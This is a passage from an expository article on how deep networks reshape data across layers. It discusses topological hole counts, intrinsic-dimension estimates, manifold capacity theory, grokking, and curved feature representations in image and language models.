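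Olah had expected networks to do this, stretching the tangled part thin and misclassifying a few points there. Olah also questioned whether it is sensible to require a flat boundary. In handwritten-digit classifiers with an error rate of 1 per cent, replacing the final softmax layer with a rule that assigns the label of the nearest training examples lowered the error by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. With enough examples, the same rule would classify the disc and the ring correctly without moving any points.

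## Holes and dimensions of the data from layer to layer

Linking numbers can be used to prove that some narrow networks cannot separate certain classes, but most trained networks are too wide for those theorems to apply. Researchers therefore measure the shape of each layer's representations to find out what these networks do to their data. Some count the shape's holes, and others estimate its dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Either way, they must infer the shape from the representations of only a few hundred or a few thousand inputs.

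### Counting holes in a cloud of points

The Betti numbers of a shape count its separate pieces, its loops and its enclosed cavities, in that order. A circle has (1, 1, 0) and a hollow sphere has (1, 0, 1). The surface of a doughnut has (1, 2, 1), with one of its two loops running round the tube and the other round the central hole.

A finite sample is a set of separate points, so it has no loops. The usual remedy is to choose a scale and link every pair of points closer together than that. We then fill in the triangle between any three points that are all linked to one another, and the tetrahedron between any four. The result is called a Vietoris–Rips complex, and a computer can calculate its Betti numbers.

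Twelve points evenly spaced round a circle of radius 1 form twelve separate pieces at scales below 0.52. At 0.52 each point joins its two neighbours, which gives one piece and one loop. The loop lasts until 1.73, when points four steps apart join. Three such points form a triangle that covers the centre, and filling it in closes the hole.

Persistent homology records the scale at which each feature appears and the scale at which it vanishes. A feature that lasts over a long range, like the loop from 0.52 to 1.73, probably belongs to the underlying shape, while a brief one is more likely an accident of sampling. But the sample has to be dense enough. If we remove three neighbouring points from the ring, the link that closes the loop forms at 1.73, the same scale as the triangle that fills it, so the loop never appears.

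### Betti numbers in trained networks

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, followed Betti numbers through thousands of trained networks. They built three artificial datasets whose topology they knew, each with two classes:

- Nine discs of one class sit in nine holes cut out of a larger disc of the other class. The discs have Betti numbers (9, 0).
- Nine solid rings of one class each link with a ring of the other. Each class has (9, 9, 0).
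- Nine hollow shells of one class each enclose a ball and lie inside a larger shell, both of the other class. The middle shells have (9, 0, 9).

The networks had four to ten layers. Most had 15 units per layer, but some had as few as 5 and others had 50. They used ReLU, tanh or leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero. Naitzat and colleagues trained at least 30 networks of each design and kept only those that made no errors on the training points and errors on only about 0.01 per cent of new ones.

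Layers stretch some regions and shrink others, so distances aren't comparable between layers. The team therefore linked each point to its k nearest neighbours and measured distance in steps along these links. They chose k and the scale, the maximum number of steps between points that count as close, so that the Betti numbers computed from the input data matched the known ones. They then used the same settings in every layer. For the discs k was 14, for the other datasets it was 35, and the scale was two steps.

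The Betti numbers fell through the layers in all three datasets, nearly always to those of a single piece without holes. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, which occasionally raised them. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest. In shallower networks, most of the reduction came in the last few layers.

Part of the reason for ReLU's speed is that it can collapse a region to a point. For example, we can pass the circle of radius 1 through two ReLU units:

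h₁ = max(0, x − 0.8)

h₂ = max(0, y − 0.8).

No point of the circle has both coordinates above 0.8, so at least one output is always zero. Most of the circle lands on (0, 0), and two short arcs become straight arms along the axes, each 0.2 long. The loop is gone, so the Betti numbers change from (1, 1) to (1, 0). A homeomorphism cannot do this, because its inverse would have to turn the two arms back into a circle.

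Naitzat and colleagues also tested real data, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They reduced each image to 50 numbers with PCA and trained networks with ten layers of ten units to tell one digit from the rest. The table gives the sum of the Betti numbers for the digit 0.

| Activation and scale | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
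| ReLU, 1.5 | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, 1.5 | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
| ReLU, 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| ReLU, 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh, 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At the smallest scale, the networks appear to simplify a very complicated shape. At the largest, the handwritten zeros form a single piece without holes from the start, so there is nothing to simplify. Nobody knows the true topology of handwritten zeros, so we can't say which scale is right. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, a 2023 survey, describes a method by Wheeler and colleagues that avoids choosing a scale by summarising the topological features at all scales in one number.

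### Merging points or only moving them closer

The results for tanh are puzzling because a tanh layer with an invertible matrix is a homeomorphism, which cannot change a Betti number, and trained square matrices are practically always invertible. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that rounding is responsible, since a computer stores tanh of a large enough number (above about 19 in double precision) as exactly 1. A simpler explanation is that the count depends on spacing as well as topology. If a layer squeezes two pieces close together, points in one become near neighbours of points in the other, and the method counts one piece although no two points have merged.

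*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) describes a method for ReLU networks that counts only real mergers, where different inputs give exactly the same output. A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and applies a different affine function in each. The method searches for pairs of points in different regions that have the same output, glues them together in the original data, and counts the holes that remain. It therefore needs no measure of distance inside the layer.

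Beshkov first repeated the earlier analysis on 7,500 to 8,000 points per dataset and saw the same rapid fall. When the program counted mergers instead, the Betti numbers fell much more gradually in all three datasets. Much of the early simplification therefore seems to consist of pieces moving close together. The new method can miss mergers because it examines only regions that contain sampled data, and it can also count a merger with a point that no real input occupies. It is too slow for large networks.

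A fall in Betti numbers may not matter for classification. A straight line can separate two rings lying side by side, although each has a hole, but not two interlocking crescents, which have none. Training still often shrinks each class towards a single point, which removes even holes that don't prevent linear separation. Because Naitzat and colleagues kept only networks that classified almost perfectly, their results can't show whether networks that simplify topology more also classify better.

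### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced an estimator called TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

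Suppose that the data near a point spread evenly over d dimensions. Once we know r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, which is (1/μ)^d. This is also the chance that r₂/r₁ is greater than μ. If F(μ) is the proportion of points whose ratio is at most μ, then 1 − F(μ) = μ^(−d), and

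d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ.

The formula doesn't include the density, so the density can vary across the dataset as long as it is roughly constant around each point. The program plots −log(1 − F(μ)) against log μ and takes the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin as the dimension. Facco and colleagues leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can change the slope. On 2,500 points from a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimated dimension was 2.01.

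Intrinsic dimension is harder to estimate when it is high. TwoNN uses the ratio of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. The median ratio is 1.41 for a dimension of 2, 1.035 for 20 and 1.007 for 100, so in high dimensions small errors in the ratios change the estimate a great deal. Samples are also far too sparse, since even two points per direction would mean 2^100 points in 100 dimensions. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, warn that existing estimators are unreliable when neighbourhoods contain too few points. TwoNN usually gives too low a value in such cases.

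The estimated dimension also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues sampled points from a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but with many more points it rose, because neighbours were then so close that the noise affected the distances between them. They recommend repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range of sizes over which the estimate stays the same.

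### Dimension rises, then falls

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers from three families (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet). For each of seven ImageNet categories, they ran 500 photographs through the networks. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the dimension rose to a peak of 100 to 120 between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network, then fell steadily. The peak values are probably too low, by the argument above.

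For about 2,000 training photographs from all categories, the dimension in the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 for the deepest ResNet to 25 for AlexNet, although these layers have 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension generally made fewer errors on new photographs. The correlation between dimension and error rate was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the ResNets alone. This doesn't show that lowering the dimension improves accuracy, because the sample is only fourteen related networks and the better ones differ in many other ways.

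Two control experiments connect the fall in dimension with learning. In an untrained VGG-16 network, the dimension hardly changed from layer to layer. When Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST, a small network memorised the training set perfectly, but the dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of shrinking.

The dimension may rise at first only because the early layers remove irrelevant differences between images. The small network showed no such rise on ordinary MNIST, so the team added a random amount of brightness to each whole image. This stretched the data so far in one direction that the measured dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to 3. After training on these images, the network showed the familiar rise and fall, and still classified about 98 per cent correctly. The early layers had presumably removed the differences in brightness, which let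 the other directions show up again. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same warning about stretched coordinates, and the dimension only fell on its own artificial data.

### Low-dimensional but not flat

A manifold can have few dimensions and still extend in many directions. Pictures of a bright spot sliding along a strip of 100 pixels form a one-dimensional manifold, because the spot's position alone identifies each picture, but PCA needs 90 directions to account for 90 per cent of their variance. On a flat manifold, the number of dimensions and the number of PCA directions would be much closer.

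In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues found that TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18, whereas PCA needed about 200 directions to capture 90 per cent of the variance. To check that TwoNN wasn't missing dimensions, they generated random points from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real data. TwoNN's estimate for these points was about a hundred times higher. The low value for the real data must therefore come from structure that correlations don't explain, which suggests a curved surface.

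This counts against the idea that layers simply flatten manifolds. In *Why Deep Learning Works*, Brahma, Wu and She (2016) had linked the success of deep networks to such flattening, but noted that it was unclear how to measure it. One possible test compares the distance between two points along the surface with the straight-line distance, since the two are equal on a flat manifold without gaps or holes. According to Ansuini and colleagues, the 2016 study found that manifolds unfolded across the layers of a small network on simple datasets. They think their own result conflicts with this, and propose that networks make classes linearly separable by reducing dimension rather than by flattening. Both findings could be true, each for the networks it was based on. A layer may also reduce curvature without removing it, and a class can be curved and still lie wholly on one side of a hyperplane.

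### The same curve in transformers

Recent measurements show a similar rise and fall in language models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) points out that these measurements are easier to interpret in one way, because every layer of a transformer usually has the same number of units. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN estimates that peak at about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 units per layer, or 1 to 3 per cent of the width. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found the peak in the middle-to-deep layers of larger models, and the pattern was already visible early in training.

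Some studies connect the peak in dimension with language processing. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found that representations first become useful for other tasks during the high-dimensional phase, and that models in which this phase starts earlier predict text better. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) found that the dimension rises and falls earlier for grammatical words, such as articles and prepositions, than for content words, such as nouns and verbs.

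The true dimension of a manifold can't rise from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove this for any layer that stretches distances by at most a constant factor L, which covers nearly all standard layers. In d dimensions, the share of the data within a small distance r of a point shrinks in proportion to r^d. The layer moves all of that data to within Lr of the point's new position, so the share within Lr can't shrink faster than r^d, and the new dimension can't exceed d. This also rules out an explanation by Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues (2024), in *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality*. They measured a rise in dimension from 32 to 94 in a ResNet and suggested that the network folds the manifold repeatedly until it fills more dimensions. Folding can make a manifold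 look higher-dimensional at a coarse scale, but it doesn't raise the true dimension.

For language models, the true dimension is even less informative. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on text length has finitely many possible inputs, so its activations in each layer form a finite set of points, which has dimension zero.

Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not indicate the underlying dimension, not even whether it is higher in one layer than another. The curves can still reflect a real change in the number of directions in which the data vary noticeably, because TwoNN measures dimension at the scale of the gaps between sample points, whereas the theorem concerns distances that shrink to zero. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a strip 100 units long and 0.01 wide. They are about 0.1 apart, so the strip looks like a line and the estimate is 1. If a layer widens the strip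 to 100 units, the estimate rises to 2, although the strip was two-dimensional all along.

Schulte and Rügamer's own measurements support this kind of reading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the dimension estimates rose and fell with an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions, and they found the same connection in image networks. But variance can't explain everything. In VGG-16, the PCA count followed much the same course through the layers before and after training, while the TwoNN curve changed from nearly flat to a pronounced hump. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) also cautions that different measures of dimension capture different properties and need not agree.

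## How many classes a layer can separate with a flat boundary

Manifold capacity directly measures whether a flat boundary can divide a layer's classes, whereas intrinsic dimension gives only the number of coordinates the data need. Capacity is the number of class manifolds per unit that a layer can hold while random two-way labellings of the classes remain linearly separable. Each labelling keeps classes whole, for example by putting cats, lorries and mushrooms on one side and dogs, boats and ferns on the other.

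### Random points

The theory begins with the perceptron, a single unit that classifies an input by whether its weighted sum is positive or negative. Without a bias, its boundary passes through the origin. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, start from a known formula for the number of labellings that such boundaries can produce for P points in N dimensions:

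2 × [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N − 1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The points must have no special alignment, such as two of them on the same line through the origin. For four points in the plane we can check the formula by hand. A line that makes a full turn about the origin sweeps over each point twice, and each time the labelling changes. It therefore produces 8 labellings out of a possible 16.

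Dividing the formula by 2^P gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. This equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When P = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, so by symmetry the probability is exactly one half. The probability falls sharply around P = 2N. With 100 units, a random labelling of 150 points is almost always separable, but a random labelling of 250 points is separable less than one time in a thousand. N units can therefore separate about 2N random points, a capacity of 2 points per unit.

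In the 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner extended this result to boundaries with a safety margin. Give each point a score, which is its weighted sum with the sign chosen so that positive means correct, and require every score to be at least k. In a large system, the influence of all the other points on one point's score behaves like a random number t from the standard normal distribution. If t is below k, the weights must make up the shortfall, which uses (k − t)² of a total budget of N. The capacity is one divided by the average amount used per point:

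α(k) = 1 / [(1 + k²)Φ(k) + kφ(k)].

Here Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below k, and φ(k) is the height of the bell curve at k. With no margin, the average is ½ and the capacity is 2, as in the coin-tossing argument. A margin of 1 reduces the capacity to 0.52, and a margin of 2 reduces it to 0.20.

### From points to balls

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, replaced the points with simple shapes. Their first case is a straight segment that extends a distance R on either side of its centre, where the unit of length is the centre's distance from the origin. The capacity for randomly placed segments is given by

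1/α = ½ + (2/π) arctan R.

The capacity for line segments falls from 2 when they are points to 1 at R = 1, where the two ends of a segment are uncorrelated and separating P segments is the same as separating 2P random points. For infinitely long lines, the capacity is still ⅔. A class can therefore contain infinitely many points without reducing the capacity to zero.

For balls of radius R in D dimensions, there is a simple approximation when D is large and R is small. Separating the balls is as hard as separating their centres with a margin of

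k = R√D.

The square root comes from the weight vector's length within the ball's space. The vector has a random component of about 1 along each of the ball's D axes, so that length is about √D. The score therefore falls by about R√D from the centre to the lowest-scoring point on the surface. The whole ball is on the correct side of the boundary only if the centre's score exceeds the threshold by at least that much.

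If the balls have 100 dimensions and a radius of 0.2, then k is 2 and the capacity is 0.20, so a layer of 1,000 units can separate about 200 classes. Halving the radius reduces k to 1 and multiplies the capacity by 2.6, so the layer can separate about 520 classes. Cutting the dimension from 100 to 25 instead would have the same effect.

This approximation needs a radius of the order of 1/√D. The 2017 paper refines it by dividing k by √(1 + R²), which changes the improvement in the example from 2.6 to 2.5 times, and reports that the refined formula works in practice from about five dimensions upwards. When k is large, it simplifies to

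α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

For R = 1 and D = 100 this gives 0.0200, and the exact result, 2/(D + 1), is 0.0198.

### Effective radius and effective dimension

The manifold of dog photographs isn't a ball, so the theory needs definitions of radius and dimension that work for irregular shapes. Chung and colleagues derive both from the boundary with the largest margin. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of anchor points, at most one per manifold, each lying on its manifold or between the manifold's points. A manifold's anchor point moves when the other classes move or their labels change, because a different part of the manifold then lies closest to the boundary.

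The effective radius R is the typical distance from the manifold's centre to its anchor point, again relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The effective dimension is

D = average of (t · s)²,

where t is a list of standard normal numbers that represents the influence of the other manifolds, and s is a vector of length 1 pointing from the centre to the resulting anchor point. For a ball, s always lies along t, so the average is the mean squared length of t, which is the ball's ordinary dimension. For an elongated shape, the anchor points cluster around the long axes and the value is smaller.

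One example is an ellipsoid with 200 axes, of which 10 have length r and 190 have length 0.1r. Its intrinsic dimension is 200, but when r is small, its effective dimension is only about 14 because the short axes hardly affect where a boundary can go. As r grows, the short axes affect the boundary more, and the effective dimension rises. A ball with the same effective radius and dimension has nearly the same capacity as the ellipsoid.

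The theory assumes that the manifolds lie in random positions, but the centres of real classes are often correlated. Researchers usually measure this correlation as the average absolute cosine of the angle between pairs of class centres. Correlation lowers capacity because a random labelling puts half of similar pairs, such as wolves and huskies, on opposite sides of the boundary.

### Capacity in image networks

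Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, extended the theory to correlated centres and applied it to AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets. They took 50 ImageNet classes at a time and sampled 4,096 units from each layer. Some manifolds contained all the photographs of a class (roughly 1,000), and others contained only the 10% that AlexNet classified most confidently. They also made smooth manifolds by shifting or shearing a single image.

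From AlexNet's pixel layer to its last hidden layer, the effective dimension of the confidently classified manifolds fell from above 80 to about 20, and their radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity at the pixel layer was no higher than for photographs assigned to classes at random, but in the last layers it was about ten times that level. Most of the increase came near the end of each network, and VGG-16 finished with a higher capacity than AlexNet.

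The starting values are weak evidence about the classes. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a cloud of M random points has a radius of 1.46 and an effective dimension of about 0.73M. A hundred or so photographs would therefore have a dimension of roughly 70 to 90 even if they had nothing in common. Effective dimensions can be compared between layers only when the number of photographs is the same, as it was here.

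Two controls link the improvement to training. In an untrained AlexNet, capacity and geometry barely improved from layer to layer. When Cohen and colleagues kept the trained network but assigned photographs to classes at random, both measures stayed at their raw-pixel values in every layer. Centre correlations fell only in the trained network.

Balls with the same measured radius and dimension as the real manifolds had almost the same capacity, so they could be used to find out what caused the increase. When only the dimension changed and the radius stayed at its pixel value, the balls still reached 90 per cent of the full capacity in early layers and 55 per cent in the last ones. Changing only the radius raised capacity slightly. Lower dimension was therefore the main source of the increase. Randomising the positions of the manifolds' centres also raised capacity, mostly in early layers,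 where the centres were most correlated.

A single operation often improved one property but worsened another. ReLU usually reduced the radius and the correlations between centres but raised the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations, reduced the radius and dimension but usually made the centres more correlated. Trained sequences of convolution, ReLU and pooling tended to reduce all three. For the smooth manifolds, the first convolutional layer removed much of the variation caused by shifting, and for the largest distortions the final capacity was nearly a hundred times the initial capacity.

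Cohen and colleagues also measured capacity by brute force to check the theory. They projected the activations onto fewer and fewer random directions until only half of the random labellings were still separable. If 50 classes reach that point at 500 directions, the capacity is 0.1. The results agreed well with the theory.

### More dimensions for the whole set of classes

In these networks, the dimension of each individual class falls, but separating the classes can require the set as a whole to occupy more dimensions. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in the brains of two macaque monkeys. The monkeys watched moving dots that created an illusory edge leaning left or right. Three features of the motion, each with two possible values, determined which way the edge leaned. The eight combinations of values form the corners of a cube.

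If we write the features as x, y and z, each either −1 or 1, the lean of the edge corresponds to the product xyz. No weighted sum of the three features has the same sign as this product at every corner, so the problem is a three-dimensional version of the square whose opposite corners belong to the same class. But linear classifiers could read the lean from the activity of 93 neurons in V2, the second visual area of the cortex. Ma and colleagues found seven perpendicular directions in this activity, one each for x, y, z, xy, yz, zx and xyz. They call the step that creates a product a "twist", because it turns opposite edges of a flat square in opposite directions.

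The counting formula for random points shows how the extra dimensions make more labellings separable. A plane in three dimensions has four adjustable numbers, including its constant, so N is 4, and for eight points the formula gives 128 separable labellings out of 256. The corners of a cube allow only 104, because some groups of four corners lie in the same plane. With seven dimensions N is 8, and all 256 labellings are separable. Ma and colleagues observed the same limits in their data, counting a labelling as separable if a classifier reached 75 per cent accuracy. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single feature never separated more than 104 labellings, however many neurons were included. The real neurons separated all 256 once the sample contained more than 81 neurons.

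The directions for single features appeared about 51 milliseconds after the stimulus, the directions for products of two features at 65, and the direction for the product of all three at 87. This order is consistent with a computation in stages, but it doesn't establish that the neurons carry out these particular multiplications. The result is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' result, since a network can separate the classes more while reducing the variation within each.

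### Adding a measure of wasted compression

A later version of the theory, introduced by Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, is known as GLUE. Its central quantity is the critical dimension, the smallest number of random directions onto which we can project the classes and still have at least an even chance of separating them. Capacity is the number of classes divided by the critical dimension, and GLUE writes it as

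α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²)/D.

This is the formula for large balls multiplied by a new factor Ψ, the utility, which lies between 0 and 1. The factor is needed because the large-ball formula grows without limit as the radius shrinks, while the capacity for random labellings can't exceed 2. For balls with 100 dimensions and a radius of 0.1, the large-ball formula gives 1.01 and the true capacity is about 0.52, so Ψ is about 0.52. At a radius of 0.01, the formula gives 100 and the true capacity is 1.7, so Ψ is 0.017. Low utility means that a layer has compressed its classes far more than separation requires.

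*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) also measures how the manifolds of different classes lie relative to one another. It uses the correlations between their centres, between their axes of variation, and between the centres of some and the axes of others.

### Predicting which networks transfer to new classes

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) found that networks that compress their training classes too much do worse on other classes, even when their capacity for the training classes is high. The researchers trained several types of network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with many different settings. All the networks scored above 99 per cent on the training images and between 88 and 95 per cent on new ones. The researchers then froze each network and trained only a new final layer on the 100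 different classes of CIFAR-100. Networks whose CIFAR-10 manifolds had low effective dimension and low utility generally did worse on these classes, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted performance only weakly and inconsistently. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

A lower dimension can therefore help a network separate familiar classes but make it harder to learn new ones. Chou and colleagues suggest that over-compressed networks rely on a few specialised features, such as using grass to recognise a cow. Their experiments establish the correlation but do not identify such features.

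They also tried to predict which of two published versions of an ImageNet network would transfer better. For 14 network designs, the same version scored better on both dimension and utility, and that version transferred better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent) on nine other datasets. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy, which was always higher for the newer version, was right 37 per cent of the time over all 20 designs.

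The advantage is smaller than it looks. The geometry favoured the older version in 13 of the 14 designs, and the published scores show that always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67 per cent. For the largest vision transformer, the geometric prediction was right on only one of nine datasets. The controlled CIFAR experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied the settings themselves.

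### Delayed generalisation

Some networks fit their training data quickly but do no better than chance on new examples until much later, when their test accuracy suddenly rises. This is called grokking. One explanation is that the last layer first memorises the training set while the network's features stay almost fixed, and the features only begin to change when test accuracy rises.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested this by measuring the representation separately from the readout, the final layer that converts it into answers. Their tasks included adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 113. The critical dimension fell gradually, with 20 to 80 per cent of its total fall on the training data, and 5 to 50 per cent on the test data, coming before test accuracy started to rise. If the features were fixed until grokking began,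 it should have stayed constant until then, so the result contradicts a strict version of the explanation. But where the early share was only 5 per cent, most of the improvement in separating new examples did come late.

During the delay, the updates to the readout suited the training examples much better than the test examples. This difference shrank as test accuracy rose, and it was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore seems to come partly from the readout starting to use a representation that improves gradually.

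The same measurements suggest that a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits has a different cause. That experiment used unusually large initial weights and only 1,000 training images. During the delay, the critical dimension rose and new linear classifiers trained on the representation became less accurate. With ordinary training, the delay and both problems disappeared.

### Separability during a language model's reasoning

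In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked how capacity changes from word to word rather than from layer to layer. They gave Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, 256 logical expressions, each made of 31 nested steps such as "True and False". The model gave the right final answer 99 per cent of the time when it wrote out the steps, and 59 per cent of the time when it had to answer immediately.

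For each step, the researchers divided the 256 expressions by whether the correct result of that step was true or false, and measured how separable the two groups of activations were. Capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell almost to chance level. It rose again, though less, when a later step needed the result, even when the model was told not to write earlier results again. The researchers found the same pattern in a task about eligibility rules written in ordinary language, and in two other models on the logic task.

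However, linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations, could still decode a result with over 90 per cent accuracy while the model worked on the next two steps. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model keeps old results in a form that it can recover but that is not ready for immediate use.

A simpler explanation for the difference could be that a probe can search every direction in the layer, whereas the critical dimension depends on random projections. If a result shifts the activations along one direction while they vary widely along many others, a probe can find that direction, but the other variation will obscure it in most random projections. A fall in capacity therefore shows that the result has become less prominent, but not necessarily that the model has set it aside. The tasks also had a fixed structure, so the pattern may not hold for more open-ended reasoning.

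### Random labels, flat boundaries and a single number

A network that recognises 1,000 objects has to separate each class from the other 999, which is much easier than separating two halves chosen at random, as in a random labelling. Chung and colleagues note that the capacity for random points grows roughly as 1/(f |log f|) when only a small fraction f of them belongs on one side. With f = 0.001 this is about 145 points per unit, compared with 2 for an even split. Manifolds get this increase in capacity only if fR² is much smaller than 1.

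Measuring capacity with random labels can also give a low score to a layer that is organised in a useful way. If all the animals lie close together and far from all the vehicles, a flat boundary can easily separate the two groups, but capacity falls because most random labellings split both groups. This is less of a problem for the language model study, which used the true labels.

Capacity also assumes a linear readout. That is right for a classifier's last layer, but a middle layer passes its output to more nonlinear layers, which may easily separate classes that a hyperplane cannot. Capacity also does not measure the performance of the best possible linear readout. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* describes capacity as how suitable the manifolds are for learning a classification, rather than the performance of an optimal decoder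 with access to every neuron.

Different geometries can also have the same capacity. For example, 40-dimensional balls of radius 1 and 100-dimensional balls of radius 0.5 both have a capacity of about 0.05. In the grokking experiments, as ordinary feedforward networks learned, their class centres became more correlated and their axes less correlated, while the reverse happened in transformers. Both ended up with better separated classes. Capacity alone can therefore show only that a network improved, and researchers need the separate measures to find out how.

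### Gradual change and late separation

The drawings of untangling suggest that every layer separates the classes a little more. Cohen and colleagues instead found modest increases in capacity through most of each network and a large one near the end, especially in the ResNets. But late gains in capacity don't mean that the earlier layers did nothing. Suppose the radius and dimension move from AlexNet's first values to its last in three equal steps. The formula for large balls then gives these capacities:

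| Radius | Dimension | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80 | 0.019 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 0.028 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.128 |

The last step accounts for about 70 per cent of the increase, although the geometry changed by the same amount at every step. The real changes were less regular, because the effective dimension rose in some intermediate layers.

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which occurs when training continues long after a network has learned to classify its training examples correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for each class shrink towards a single point. The class centres become equally distant from one another, and the vectors to them from their common average become separated by equal angles. For K classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), the only value at which K vectors of equal length, separated by equal angles, add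 up to zero. However these centres are divided into two groups, a flat boundary can separate the groups.

AlexNet's last hidden layer, with a radius of 0.8, is far from collapse. Collapse isn't necessarily desirable, since over-compressed networks transfer poorly. Chou and colleagues found that measures of collapse predicted transfer less consistently than effective dimension and utility did. They also cite earlier work in which collapse extended to new classes when the network had learned from enough classes and examples.

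Frosst, Papernot and Hinton reported in 2019 that training a network to keep its classes mixed in the hidden layers slightly improved its accuracy on new data. They suggested that this encourages the network to find similarities that don't depend on class. Their result counts against the idea that a good network separates its classes as early as possible. But they measured mixing by comparing distances within and between classes, which doesn't measure linear separability. Two large parallel sheets of points, one per class and very close together, are mixed by their measure, yet a flat boundary between the sheets separates the two classes completely.

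## Curved representations inside language models

Besides separating classes, a language model must compute with quantities, for example to answer "What is six months after August?" or to start a new line before the text overruns the margin. How a layer arranges a quantity's values in activation space can make that computation easier or harder.

Chris Olah's 2014 essay described layers as deformations of space, but by 2025 Olah had largely moved on from that approach. In a May 2025 online comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, Olah wrote that a decade of trying to understand networks through topology had brought little progress. Olah considered it more useful to think of concepts as directions in activation space, and of connected concepts as circuits that carry out the network's computations. Five months later, however, Olah and other researchers at Anthropic published a study in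 which the simplest explanation of how a language model counts is based on a curve.

### Straight directions and curved features

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. In its usual form, each feature has a fixed direction, a stronger feature extends further along it, and a layer's activations are the sum of all the active features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah separates two claims within this hypothesis, first that every feature is one-dimensional, and second that features add together and that making a feature stronger only lengthens its vector.

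A feature can add and scale in this way without being one-dimensional. Suppose a layer represents the time as a two-dimensional vector that points like a clock hand, in the direction (cos θ, sin θ). The hour sets the vector's direction, a stronger mention of the time makes it longer, and the layer can add it to the vectors of other features. Each hour has its own direction, so a search for "three o'clock" alone would find just one, but the directions for all the hours form a circle, with similar directions for nearby hours. Olah considers adding and scaling more important than being one-dimensional, because most methods for analysing networks could adapt to multidimensional features but not to features that don't add.

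### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that cannot be reduced to simpler ones. It counts a feature as reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, as might happen with latitude and longitude, or if it is made of parts that are never active together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog.

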